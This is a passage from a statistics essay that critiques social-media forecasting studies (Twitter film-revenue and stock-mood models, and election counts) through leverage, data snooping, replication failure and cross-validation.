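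*New Moon* and *Avatar* may also explain part of the improvement from 0.81 to 0.95 when seven daily tweet-rates replaced the average. A single line can't fit both films closely, and its errors on them account for roughly 6 of the 19 percentage points it leaves unexplained. Seven daily rates give the regression several ways to separate the two films, and the theatre count adds another, since *New Moon* opened in 4,024 theatres and *Avatar* in 3,452.

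The tweet model's narrow win over the Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX) model is just as fragile. If both models had eight predictors, a single film could produce the gap of 0.008 in adjusted R-squared. This would happen if the tweet model fitted *New Moon* perfectly, the HSX model missed the film's opening by $11 million, or 8 per cent, and their errors on the other 23 films were equal.

### Leverage and Cook's distance

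Leverage measures how strongly one case's position among the predictors lets it pull the fitted line towards itself. If a film's revenue had been $1 million higher and the researchers had refitted the model, the fitted value for that film would have risen by its leverage, h, times $1 million. With one predictor, x, the formula is

h = 1/n + (x − mean of x)² / (sum of all squared deviations of x)

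Leverage depends only on the predictors, so a film with an unusual tweet-rate has high leverage however much it earns. With k predictors and n films, the average leverage is always (k + 1)/n. For one predictor and 24 films, that is 2/24, or 0.083. For the eight-predictor model, it is 9/24, or 0.375, so an extra $1 million of revenue would have raised a film's own fitted value by $375,000 on average. In the calculation with 21 films at 100 tweets per hour, *New Moon* has a leverage of 0.56 and *Avatar* 0.44, which together make up half of the total leverage in the sample.

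An invented example shows what one such case can do. Eight small films and one large one have these figures:

| Tweets per hour | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening ($ million) | 12 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 13 | 35 |

Among the eight small films, the correlation is 0.09. Adding the large ninth film raises it to 0.91 and R-squared from 0.01 to 0.82. The p-value drops from about 0.8 to below 0.001, although the data still show no evidence that tweets help distinguish the small films from one another.

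The ninth film's leverage is 0.97. The line passes within $0.6 million of it, so a search for large residuals would not pick it out. Yet a line fitted to the other eight films gives it $15.1 million, which is $19.9 million too low. (That miss equals the residual divided by 1 − h, a shortcut that also serves for testing a model on each case in turn.)

Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, combines leverage with the size of the residual:

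D = e² / ((k + 1)s²) × h / (1 − h)²

Here e is the case's residual and s² is the estimated variance of the residuals. D measures how far the fitted values for all the cases would move if the researcher deleted this one. Statisticians often treat a D above 1 as a reason to look closely at a case, and the ninth film's D is about 11.

*New Moon* really did attract that many tweets and that much money, so its high values are not errors. If the relation is a straight line all the way up, an extreme film helps to fix its slope, but it is hard to check that the line is straight when few films lie between the hits and the rest. Fisher's method, which gives a confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.96 for the correlation, also assumes bell-shaped data. Correlations vary more from sample to sample when the data have heavy tails, as they do here, so the interval should probably be wider.

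### Logarithms, ranks and percentage errors

A common remedy is to replace revenue and tweet-rate with their logarithms:

log(revenue) = β₀ + β₁ × log(tweet-rate)

Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so the step from $5 million to $10 million is as large as the step from $50 million to $100 million. The coefficient β₁ now gives roughly the percentage change in revenue associated with a 1 per cent change in tweet-rate, and the model treats forecast errors as proportions of revenue rather than as dollar amounts. The logarithmic model also can't forecast negative revenue, which a linear model in dollars can. Mestyán and colleagues' linear model gave negative forecasts for some very unpopular films and in general fitted small films less well.

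In the 24-film sample, though, taking logarithms would mostly replace one dominant film with another. *New Moon*'s share falls to 16 per cent, but *Transylmania*'s rises from 2 per cent to 38. *Transylmania* took $262 per theatre that weekend, and its 2.75 tweets per hour would also give it high leverage. A high R-squared in logarithms would therefore depend heavily on how well the model predicted this one film's low revenue.

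If the errors are symmetrical in logarithms, converting a logarithmic forecast back into dollars gives the median revenue of films with that tweet-rate, which is lower than their average. If the errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, the average is 13 per cent higher than the median.

Rank correlation avoids both extremes. It replaces each value with its place in the order, so *New Moon* ranks first and would still rank first if it had taken $78 million. In the invented example, adding the ninth film raises the rank correlation only from 0.14 to 0.40. Rank correlation shows whether films with more tweets tend to earn more, but not how much more, so it can't replace a measure of error. Asur and Huberman concluded that attention is strongly correlated with a film's future "ranking", but they reported no rank correlation.

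Forecasters should give errors in dollars and in percentages alongside R-squared. Asur and Huberman gave one relative measure, which they called the adjusted mean absolute percentage/relative error. It was 0.56 for their main model, 1.22 for one using the average tweet-rate and theatre count, and 3.82 for Zhang and Skiena's news-based model. They gave no formula or unit. If 0.56 were a percentage, the main model would typically miss a $13 million opening by about $74,000, which is hard to reconcile with its typical residual of $5.2 million. The figure makes more sense as a ratio, meaning an average miss of around 56 per cent.

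An average miss of that size is compatible with an R-squared of 0.98, because large percentage errors on small films add little to the sum of squared dollar errors. But a single small film can distort an average of percentage errors. A $5 million error on *Transylmania* is about 1,900 per cent of its revenue and would add 79 percentage points to the average for 24 films. The median percentage error is safer because one extreme value has little effect on it.

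### The films that are missing

The balance between hits and ordinary films also depends on which films the researchers included. Asur and Huberman required a Friday opening, a wide release and a title they could reliably search for. The narrowest release on their list is *The Imaginarium of Doctor Parnassus*, with 607 theatres. If a wide release means at least 600 theatres, The Numbers' charts show 32 new films opening wide on a Friday between 13 November and 26 February, the dates of the first and last films in the study. The study includes 22 of them, plus two that expanded from a limited release.

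The ten missing films are:

- *2012* ($65.2 million)
- *Valentine's Day* ($56.3 million)
- *Shutter Island* ($41 million)
- *The Wolfman* ($31.5 million)
- *Percy Jackson & the Olympians* ($31.2 million)
- *It's Complicated* ($22.1 million)
- *Cop Out* ($18.2 million)
- *Planet 51* ($12.3 million)
- *Brothers* ($9.5 million)
- *Everybody's Fine* ($3.9 million)

The figure for *Shutter Island* is from the Los Angeles Times' *Movie Projector* (2010). The Numbers' *Weekly (Fri-Thu) Domestic Chart Starting on February 19, 2010* (2010) lists the film in 2,991 theatres. *Precious*, *Nine*, *The Lovely Bones*, *Crazy Heart* and *An Education* are also absent. All five first passed 600 theatres on a Friday after a limited release.

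Other films are missing for clear reasons. According to The Numbers' *Weekend Domestic Chart for November 27, 2009* (2009), the comedy *Old Dogs* had already taken $7.3 million before its first Friday, so it fails the Friday rule. The Numbers' *Weekend Domestic Chart for November 6, 2009* (2009) lists *Disney's A Christmas Carol*, *The Men Who Stare at Goats* and *The Fourth Kind* as new releases. A study that began collecting tweets in November could not have had a full week of them before that date.

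Ambiguous titles explain only some of the ten omissions. *2012* is ambiguous, and a February search for "Valentine's Day" would have picked up tweets about the holiday. But *Shutter Island*, *Percy Jackson* and *Planet 51* are distinctive titles, and the study kept *Armored*, *Legion* and *Leap Year*, which are ordinary words or phrases. It also kept *Avatar*, although Twitter users called their profile pictures avatars. Asur and Huberman said they chose keywords carefully and checked the results, but any unrelated tweets would affect the result more for *Avatar* than for almost any other film because of its leverage.

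All four wide releases of 12 and 19 February are missing, possibly because data collection was interrupted. The paper doesn't explain the omissions, and nothing in it suggests that the researchers dropped films because they fitted badly.

Leaving out ten films changed the distribution of openings in the sample. Their median opening is $26.7 million, twice the median of the 24 films in the study. The study has no film with an opening between the $34.1 million of *The Blind Side* and the $62.3 million of *Sherlock Holmes*. *Shutter Island* and *Valentine's Day* would have fallen in that gap and could have helped to show whether the relation is linear. Including all ten would have reduced *New Moon*'s share of the variation from 63 per cent to 52 per cent.

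The exclusions also make the method less useful to studios, which need forecasts even for films whose titles are common phrases. In this period, the study covered only about two-thirds of the new films that met its first two rules. Mestyán and colleagues noted that most of the 24 films were relatively successful, and considered it an open question whether the Twitter model would work for films of medium or low popularity.

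### Why a studio might want the hits to count most

Weighting films by squared dollars can be a reasonable choice. A studio earns most of its money from a few releases. Among these 24 films, the top three took half of the combined opening revenue. A 10 per cent error on *New Moon* is $14 million, more than the entire opening of the median film. If a company's losses grow with the square of its dollar errors, then R-squared in dollars measures what matters to it, and a model that ranks small comedies badly but predicts blockbusters accurately may be the better purchase.

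That reasoning suits a large studio better than a distributor with one modest film. Four wide releases each opened below $10 million on the first weekend of December 2009, and the Los Angeles Times' *First look* (2009) reported that all four would probably struggle to make a profit despite their modest budgets. For films like these, a forecasting error of $5 million could change how much a distributor decides to spend on advertising.

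Even for the large studio, giving the hits more weight does not provide more of them to learn from. The study includes three openings above $60 million and leaves out *2012*, which would have been the fourth.

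## Choosing predictors after seeing the outcomes

The Stein formula gives the main Twitter model a predictive R-squared of 0.956, on the assumption that Asur and Huberman chose its eight predictors before looking at the revenues. Choosing predictors, cases or the form of a model by how well they match known outcomes is called data snooping, and it can produce a close fit between unrelated variables.

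### The best of many useless predictors

Suppose a researcher has the opening revenues of 24 films and m columns of unrelated numbers, such as how often people tweeted m words that have nothing to do with cinema. Every column will correlate with revenue to some extent by chance. For a single column, the likely size of that correlation follows from

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

If the data are normal and unrelated, this quantity has a known distribution, Student's t with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Among m columns, about one should exceed the value of t that a single column has a probability of 1/m of exceeding in either direction. Turning the formula round converts that value into a correlation:

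r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

With 100 columns and 24 films, t is 2.82 and r is 2.82 / √(7.95 + 22), or 0.52. The table gives the results for longer searches and for a sample of 312 films.

| Unrelated candidates (m) | t, 24 films | Correlation, 24 films | R-squared, 24 films | Correlation, 312 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.82 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.79 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.69 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

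If the columns are independent of one another, the chance that at least one exceeds the level in the table is about 63 per cent.

This calculation assumes bell-shaped data, but neither revenue nor Twitter traffic fits that assumption. It turns the study's p-value for the average tweet-rate, 3.65 × 10⁻⁹, into a search of about 270 million unrelated candidates before one was likely to match revenue as closely. But people might, for example, tweet a word at a steady rate except for a burst in the week before one of the 24 films. If that film happens to be *New Moon*, the word's correlation with revenue is 0.81. The formula puts the chance of a correlation that high at about one in 600,000, although the burst has a one in 24 chance of coming before *New Moon*. A search through 50 such words would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one with that correlation.

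### Freedman's experiment

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed that a common way of simplifying a regression can make noise look meaningful. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and used 50 of the columns to predict the remaining one. He then dropped the weakest predictors and reran the regression on the same data with the rest.

Freedman did this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times, keeping the predictors whose p-values in the first regression were below 0.25. R-squared averaged 0.50 with all 50 predictors and 0.31 after screening. But the average p-value for the whole model fell from 0.50 to 0.011, which most journals would accept as evidence of a real relation.

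About one in four useless predictors passes such a screen, so the second regression had 12 or 13 predictors on average. If Alexej had picked that many at random, R-squared would have averaged about 0.13. Screening more than doubled it by selecting the predictors that happened to match the outcome, and the second p-value wasn't corrected for the 37 or so he had discarded. Adjusted R-squared doesn't correct for them either, so it would be about 0.21 for a typical screened model, when the true figure is zero.

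Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a smaller version with 40 cases and 20 random predictors. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values. The true coefficients were all zero, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained zero only 41.9 per cent of the time. With a stricter entry threshold of p = 0.05, none of the intervals would contain zero, because a predictor enters the model only when its interval excludes zero.

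Selection also exaggerates effects that are real but weak. Lukacs and colleagues gave one predictor a true coefficient of 0.05 and found that its estimate averaged 0.168 in the models that included it. With 40 cases, a predictor this weak is usually selected only when chance has inflated its estimate.

Best-subset regression searches more thoroughly, trying combinations of the candidates and keeping the one with the highest R-squared. Rencher and Pun (1980) simulated this with predictors unrelated to the outcome and found that R-squared was especially inflated when there were more candidates than cases. Kennedy cites their finding that selection can double the expected R-squared. In Kennedy's simulations, the nine candidates had some predictive value, with a population R-squared of 0.12 or 0.20, but the selected models' in-sample R-squared was still too high by about 0.15 with 70 cases and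 0.07 with 150. The excess was similar whether the final model kept five predictors or seven.

### The choices in a social-media study

Few researchers test a thousand random columns. A study of social media nevertheless involves many decisions, each with several reasonable answers:

- **Keywords:** the film's title alone, or also its hashtags and stars
- **Time window:** the last day before the outcome, the last week or the last month
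- **Sentiment scorer:** a list of positive and negative words, a trained classifier, or a language model with any of countless possible prompts
- **Lag:** how many days pass between the posts and the outcome
- **Cases:** which films, parties or trading days to include
- **Transformation:** dollars, logarithms or ranks

Three options for each of six analytic decisions would allow 729 different analyses. Many would give similar results, so they offer fewer than 729 independent chances of a lucky fit, but far more than one.

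A researcher can exploit these chances without meaning to. Someone who tries a one-week window, gets a poor fit and then thinks of a good reason to prefer two weeks may sincerely believe the reason. Even if a researcher runs only one analysis, the p-value is valid only if they would have run the same analysis on different data. Selection can also happen between research teams. If 20 teams each test one useless predictor and only the team with a significant result publishes, readers see one honest analysis and don't learn about the other 19.

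Asur and Huberman reported 19 distinct regressions: seven for opening-weekend revenue, two for HSX prices, four for all the films showing on a weekend and six for second-weekend revenue. This modest number of tests does little to weaken their main finding. Multiplying the p-value for the average tweet-rate by 19, a standard correction for 19 tests, gives 7 × 10⁻⁸.

They also gave reasons other than fit for many of their choices. They started from the hypothesis that films people talk about a lot will draw large audiences, and tweet-rate is the obvious way to measure how much people talk about a film. They limited the sample to Friday releases for consistency, and they followed each film from the week before release because promotion peaks then. They expected sentiment to matter more after release, once people had seen the film, and confirmed that opinionated tweets became more common then.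 They had also expected promotional links to predict revenue well, and they published the disappointing result.

The paper gives no reason for other choices, such as using seven daily rates instead of three or fourteen, and dollars instead of logarithms. It concludes that sentiment improves forecasts only after release, but its tables contain no opening-weekend regression that includes sentiment. The researchers either ran one and left it out or inferred the result from the scarcity of opinionated tweets before release. Because they wrote the paper after the films had opened, readers can't check which of their reasons they had before seeing the results.

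### Twitter mood and the Dow Jones

Seven months after the film study, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010) published *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, which attracted even more attention. They collected 9.85 million tweets from 28 February to 19 December 2008 and kept those in which people described their own state with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me". They then calculated seven daily measures of public mood from these tweets. One was the ratio of positive to negative words. The other six, which they named Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy, came from a psychological questionnaire whose 72 terms they had expanded to 964.

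They then tested whether mood helped to predict daily changes in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. They used a Granger test, which compares two regressions. The first predicts today's change in the index from its changes over the past n days, and the second adds a mood measure from the same n days. A low p-value means that adding the mood data improved the fit by more than would usually happen by chance.

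Bollen and colleagues ran 49 tests, one for each of the seven measures at each n from one to seven days, and marked every p-value below 0.10. If mood were irrelevant and the tests independent, about five would pass (49 × 0.10 = 4.9), and seven did. Five of the seven were for Calm, at two to six days, with a lowest p-value of 0.013. This cluster is weaker evidence than it looks because the five tests overlap heavily. The six-day regression contains all the mood data in the two-day one, so a single chance match could produce all five results.

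The paper's headline result came from a second stage. Bollen and colleagues trained a neural network on data up to 28 November and had it predict whether the Dow would rise or fall on each of the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. They compared eight sets of inputs, all including the previous three days of the index.

| Inputs besides past prices | Days correct out of 15 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
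| Positive/negative ratio | 11 |
| Calm | 13 |
| Calm and Alert | 9 |
| Calm and Sure | 7 |
| Calm and Vital | 9 |
| Calm and Kind | 11 |
| Calm and Happy | 12 |

The best network was right on 13 of the 15 days, or 86.7 per cent (the abstract gives 87.6, apparently with two digits swapped). Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right with probability (105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵, or 0.37 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the network's true accuracy runs from 60 to 98 per cent, so 15 days are too few to tell whether the network is slightly better than chance or almost always right.

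A coin flip is also too weak a comparison, since the network without any mood data was right on 11 days in December. The test's only evidence for Calm is that adding it raised this by two days, to 13. A method with the original success rate would get at least 13 right about one time in five.

Bollen and colleagues recognised that a favourable test period could mislead. They calculated that their data contained about 10.9 periods of this length, and that the chance of a result this good in at least one of them was 3.4 per cent. However, they did not account for having tried eight sets of inputs. Treating these as eight separate attempts in each period raises the chance to about 28 per cent. Because the inputs overlap, the true chance is lower than that, though still above 3.4 per cent.

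The three weeks were chosen because the market had calmed down and no unusual public events took place. Someone could make that choice without checking the network's accuracy, but only after the three weeks were over. A trader would also have had to use the network in October, when the market was collapsing.

### The failed replication

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, tried to reproduce the result with tweets they bought from Twitter. They used the same search phrases and estimated that they had about 90 per cent of the original tweets, the rest having been deleted. The original mood-scoring program was proprietary and their questions about it got no meaningful answer, so they built their own measures of calm from the same questionnaire.

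Lachanski and Pav also extended the period backwards. They say that Bollen and colleagues had access to tweets from 2006 onwards and gave no reason for starting at the end of February 2008. The table compares the original p-values for Calm with those for the replication's word-count measure, first for the original period and then for the period extended back to July 2007.

| Days of past mood | Original study | Replication, original period | Replication, extended period |
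|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

All five replication results are significant at the 10 per cent level in the original period, but none is in the longer period, even though Lachanski and Pav favoured finding an effect by reporting the lowest p-value from several ways of handling weekends. Their second measure, from a standard sentiment program, was significant at one lag in the original period and at none in the longer one.

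Lachanski and Pav concluded that the pattern was consistent with data snooping and suspected that someone had chosen the start date to lower the p-values. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Twitter was much smaller in 2007, so the early mood measurements are noisier, and that noise would weaken even a real effect. Lachanski and Pav also had plenty of freedom in their own analysis. They estimated 1,155 models and chose their main measure partly because its graph resembled the original. Without the original program, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the dates and how much from the scoring.

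Their test on later data avoids some of these difficulties. They fitted models to data up to 3 November 2008 and predicted the direction of the Dow on the next 40 trading days. When they fitted the models to the original period, a linear regression was right on 60 per cent of days with or without mood, while adding mood raised a more flexible method's accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent. When they used the longer period, adding mood raised the linear model's accuracy from 60 to 62.5 per cent and lowered the flexible method's from 67.5 to 57.5 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant.

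Lachanski and Pav identified another possible flaw in the original Granger tests. Bollen and colleagues described rescaling each day's mood by the average of the days before and after it, which would let information from the future into the predictor. They said they had not done this for the neural network, but did not make clear whether they had done it for the Granger tests.

A London hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and set out to trade on the method. It shut down less than a year after it began, in early 2012 according to the abstract of *Shy of the Character Limit*, and its owners later auctioned the business for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Funds close for many reasons, so the failure alone is weak evidence. It is hard to square with 86.7 per cent accuracy, though. Pav had calculated that a fund with that accuracy would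 have a Sharpe ratio above 8. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns.)

### A longer record of market signals

Social media may still contain information about share prices even though one mood measure failed. In *Market Signals from Social Media*, Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) built daily indexes of investor sentiment and attention from millions of posts on Twitter, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha between 2013 and 2021. They used posts about particular companies rather than statements about how people felt.

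They found that the market tended to fall over the 20 days after high sentiment, reversing an earlier rise. It also tended to fall after high attention, continuing an earlier decline. A trading strategy that used both indexes earned an average of 4.6 per cent a year above the safe return, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. That is valuable if it lasts, but a small fraction of what the Twitter-mood paper implied.

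Nine years contain about 2,270 trading days. With that many independent cases, the best of 1,000 unrelated predictors would reach a correlation of only about 0.07, compared with 0.63 for 24 cases, so snooping is much less likely to produce a high correlation. It is still a risk, because Cookson and colleagues also had to choose platforms, companies and weights, and in finance even a tiny correlation can look profitable. They checked some of these choices by repeating the analysis. The results were similar when they left company news in the signals, and similar but noisier when they weighted all companies equally.

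### The German election of 2009

Election studies have far fewer outcomes. Tumasjan and colleagues (2010) counted tweets that mentioned parties in Germany's parliament or their politicians, and compared each party's share of the tweets with its share of the vote in September 2009. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) gives the average error of the tweet shares as 1.65 percentage points, slightly larger than that of the polls.

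Jungherr and colleagues (2011) repeated the count with different collection periods and a different set of parties. Tumasjan and colleagues had stopped collecting tweets on 19 September, eight days before the vote. When Jungherr and colleagues used other periods, including one that ran up to the election, the error varied considerably and was larger than 1.65 points. When they counted every party on the ballot instead of only those already in parliament, the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom, came first in the count, though it won no seats.

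Leaving out small parties is defensible, since pollsters often group them as "others" and a researcher could announce the rule in advance. The end date is harder to defend because every other study in Gayo-Avello's comparison collected tweets until the election. Tumasjan and colleagues replied that tweets could complement polls but not replace them, and that prediction had not been their main finding. Gayo-Avello found this reply unconvincing in a separate survey, *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), noting that Tumasjan and colleagues had promised in their title to predict elections.

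Six American races in 2010 show how much the choice of method can matter. Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello applied two methods to each race, one that counted tweets and one that scored their sentiment with a word list. The table gives the average error in percentage points and whether each method predicted the winner.

| Race | Tweet count | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6.3, wrong | 1.2, right |
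| Colorado | 24.6, wrong | 12.4, right |
| Nevada | 2.1, right | 4.7, wrong |
| California | 3.8, right | 6.3, wrong |
| Kentucky | 39.6, right | 1.2, right |
| Delaware | 26.5, wrong | 19.8, wrong |

Each method picked three winners out of six, no better than chance. But someone who reported whichever method had worked in each race could claim five out of six. Published studies of single elections allow the same selection, because researchers have no agreed way of counting a "vote" on Twitter. Gayo-Avello found that some studies used all tweets, some counted users and others scored sentiment, over periods from one week to three years. None of the studies surveyed had published its forecast before the election.

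### Remedies and their costs with 24 cases

The most direct remedy is preregistration: researchers publish a dated plan before they know the outcomes. For a film study, the plan would specify the search terms for each title, the days of tweets to count, the rule for including films and the regression formula. The researchers could still explore the data afterwards, as long as they labelled the results as exploration. The drawback is that they must commit to a plan before they know what works. If a one-week window turns out to be a poor choice, they need new films to test a better one, and Asur and Huberman took three months to collect 24.

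Researchers who have already run many tests can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the Twitter-mood paper, the threshold becomes 0.10 / 49, or about 0.002, and the lowest p-value, 0.013 for Calm, is well above that. But the correction is too severe when tests overlap, as these did, so the result depends on which tests count as separate. If all the lags for one mood are treated as nearly the same test, the threshold is 0.10 / 7, or about 0.014, and Calm just passes.

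In a small sample, correcting for multiple tests also makes real relationships harder to detect. With 24 films, correcting for 49 tests raises the correlation needed for significance at the 5 per cent level from 0.40 to 0.63. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.50 would reach the lower threshold about 70 per cent of the time, but the higher one only about 20 per cent of the time.

Another remedy is to report every reasonable specification (each combination of keywords, window, scorer and so on) instead of one. Readers can then see whether the result depends on a particular choice, as it did in Germany. This record matters more when the search is automated. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can try thousands of specifications, but the program can log every attempt. Agreement between specifications is weaker evidence than it looks because they all use the same cases. *New Moon*,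 for example, would still dominate the results if hundreds of regressions were run in dollars.

Penalised regression tackles the problem while fitting the model. The lasso, a common version, chooses coefficients to minimise

RSS + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A predictor has to improve the fit enough to pay for its coefficient, and the lasso sets the coefficients of most weak ones to exactly zero.

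With 24 films and 1,000 candidates, a penalty strong enough to keep out the best useless predictor would have to exclude correlations up to about 0.63, so it would also exclude a genuine predictor with a correlation of 0.50. It would admit a predictor with a correlation of 0.90 but shrink its coefficient by 70 per cent, making the forecasts for big films far too low. A weaker penalty keeps more genuine predictors and shrinks their coefficients less, but it also admits more useless predictors. Researchers usually choose the penalty's strength, λ, by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly fit the model to part of the sample and test it on the rest. They must repeat the whole selection of predictors each time. With so few films, moving one film from one part to the other can change the chosen λ a great deal.

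Lukacs and colleagues recommend averaging many models instead of selecting one. They fitted all 1,048,576 combinations of their 20 random predictors and gave more weight to the models that fitted well for their size. The resulting 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 41.9 per cent after stepwise selection. Averaging slightly underestimated the coefficient of the weak but real predictor, giving 0.031 instead of 0.05. Eight film predictors would give only 256 models to average. But neither averaging nor a penalty can account for a keyword list or time window that the researchers tried and dropped before they listed the candidate predictors. Lukacs and colleagues advise using earlier research and theory to keep the list of candidates short.

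## Testing a model on cases it has not seen

An out-of-sample test checks a model's forecasts on cases that were not used to choose or estimate the model. The Stein formula only estimates the result of such a test. Asur and Huberman reported no out-of-sample test of their revenue models. They cross-validated only the sentiment classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 98 per cent of tweets. That figure measures accuracy in labelling individual tweets and does not show how large the error in a revenue forecast would be.

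### Predictive R-squared and mean absolute error

Predictive R-squared has the same form as ordinary R-squared, but researchers compute it from forecasts of cases they did not use in fitting:

predictive R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

The average must come from the films used to fit the model, since a forecaster can't know the average of films that haven't opened yet. Unlike the ordinary R-squared of a least-squares model with an intercept, predictive R-squared can fall below zero, and it has no lower limit.

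Mean absolute error is the average size of a model's misses, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If a model misses three films by $2 million, $3 million and $10 million, its mean absolute error is $5 million. It is in dollars, and one very large miss affects it less than it affects a measure that squares the errors.

### Four tests on 24 films

In the simplest test, a researcher holds out a single group of eight films chosen at random, fits the model to the other 16 and uses it to forecast the eight openings. The result depends heavily on which films are drawn. *New Moon* has a one in three chance of landing in the test group. If it does, the model has to forecast an opening almost twice as large as any in the data used to fit it, and the error on that one film will dominate the score. If it doesn't, the test can't show how the model handles a film of that size. There are 735,471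 ways to choose eight films from 24, and drawing again after a disappointing result is a form of data snooping.

Leave-one-out testing avoids the draw. The researcher removes one film, fits the model to the other 23, forecasts the missing film, and repeats this for all 24. For least-squares regression there is a shortcut that needs only one fit, to the full sample:

leave-one-out error = e / (1 − h)

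Here e is the film's ordinary residual and h is its leverage, the fraction of any change in a film's revenue that passes into its own fitted value. To see why the formula works, suppose a model fitted to the other 23 films forecasts *New Moon*. If the film's revenue had equalled the forecast, adding it to the sample would not have moved the line. Its actual revenue is d dollars higher, which raises its fitted value by h × d. The residual e is therefore (1 − h) × d, so the forecast error d is e / (1 − h).

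At the average leverage in the eight-predictor model, 0.375, leaving a film out makes its error 1.6 times as large. At a leverage of 0.95, 1 − h is 0.05, so the error becomes twenty times as large. A film with that leverage and a residual of $3 million looks well predicted, but a model fitted without it would miss it by $60 million. Asur and Huberman did not publish the films' leverages. If *New Moon* had these values, its error alone would limit the leave-one-out predictive R-squared to at most 0.85, however well the model forecast the other 23 films.

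In K-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the films into K groups and forecasts each group from a model fitted to the rest. With six groups of four, each model uses 20 films. Films that opened on the same weekend should stay in the same group if possible, because their errors may be related. The researcher then shuffles the films into new groups, repeats the procedure perhaps 100 times, and averages the results. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one grouping, but every round uses the same 24 films.

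The table shows the accuracy that the Stein formula implies for the eight-predictor model under each design, assuming the best possible equation has an R-squared of 0.973.

| Test | Films used in each fit | Expected predictive R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Single held-out group of eight | 16 | 0.933 |
| Six-fold cross-validation | 20 | 0.949 |
| Leave-one-out | 23 | 0.954 |
| No films held out (final model) | 24 | 0.956 |

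All three tests therefore slightly understate the accuracy of the model the researcher would use, which is fitted to all 24 films, and holding out eight films understates it the most.

The remaining design splits the films by release date. Sixteen of the films opened by 15 January 2010 and eight opened from 22 January onwards, so a researcher could fit the model to the earlier films and forecast the later ones. In a rolling version, the researcher adds each weekend's results to the data before making the next forecasts. The model would use 16 films to forecast the three that opened on 22 January, 19 for the two on 29 January, 21 for the two on 5 February and 23 for *The Crazies*. A studio would use the model in the same way, to forecast new films from earlier ones. Splitting by date can also reveal a change over time, such as growth in the number of Twitter users. Random groups tend to hide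 such a change, because the researcher may use films from February to forecast one from November.

The later films also show why predictive R-squared should be reported with a measure of error in dollars. Three hits raised the average opening of the 16 earlier films to $27.6 million. The eight later films averaged $15.2 million, and none opened above $30.5 million. A forecast that ignored Twitter and used the median of the earlier films, about $9.5 million, for all eight would have had a predictive R-squared of 0.59. The earlier average is such a poor guess for the later films that almost any lower number would be more accurate.

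The Stein formula implies a typical error of about $8.1 million for the eight-predictor model when it is fitted to 16 films. If its errors on the later films were normal and of that size, predictive R-squared would be 0.67 and the mean absolute error would be $6.5 million, against $7 million when the median is used as the forecast. The model would probably do better than this, since its errors are likely to be smaller on mid-sized films than on hits. But it could have an expected accuracy of 0.933 across the full range of films and still have almost no advantage over the median on the films that opened that winter after the hits.

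### How uncertain the test results are

Suppose the forecasts for eight held-out films had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual revenues. Fisher's method gives the transformed correlation a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.447, which leads to a 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 0.98 for the correlation itself. The forecasts could be nearly perfect, or they could account for less than a third of the variation in revenues, even after correcting their overall level and spread.

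Cross-validation tests all 24 films, but its results also vary a lot. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated a classifier that was right 75 per cent of the time on new cases. With 100 cases, cross-validation often put its accuracy about 10 percentage points too high or too low. Much of this error comes from testing so few cases. If a coin is weighted to land heads 75 per cent of the time, about nine in ten sets of 100 independent tosses will come within 7 points of that figure. For 24 tosses the margin is about 15 points, so a method with a true accuracy of 75 per cent could easily score 60 or 90.

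Real test sets show similar variation. Varoquaux examined a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, in which the organisers scored every entry on one group of 30 people and another of 28. A method's two scores commonly differed by as much as 15 points.

Trying many methods on a noisy test also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Varoquaux took brain-scan data and reversed the labels in half the recording sessions, so that no method should have beaten 50 per cent accuracy. He then cross-validated almost 50 standard combinations of settings. The scores ranged from 44 to 52 per cent with all 12 sessions, but the best reached 71 per cent with four.

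Researchers often underestimate the uncertainty in a cross-validation estimate because they calculate it from the spread of the errors as if the errors were independent. They are related, because each case helps to test one model and to fit others. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a problem with 90 cases and 1,000 possible predictors. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. *Validating the Validation* (2019), which adapted Varoquaux's simulations to another measure of accuracy, also found the usual error bars too narrow.

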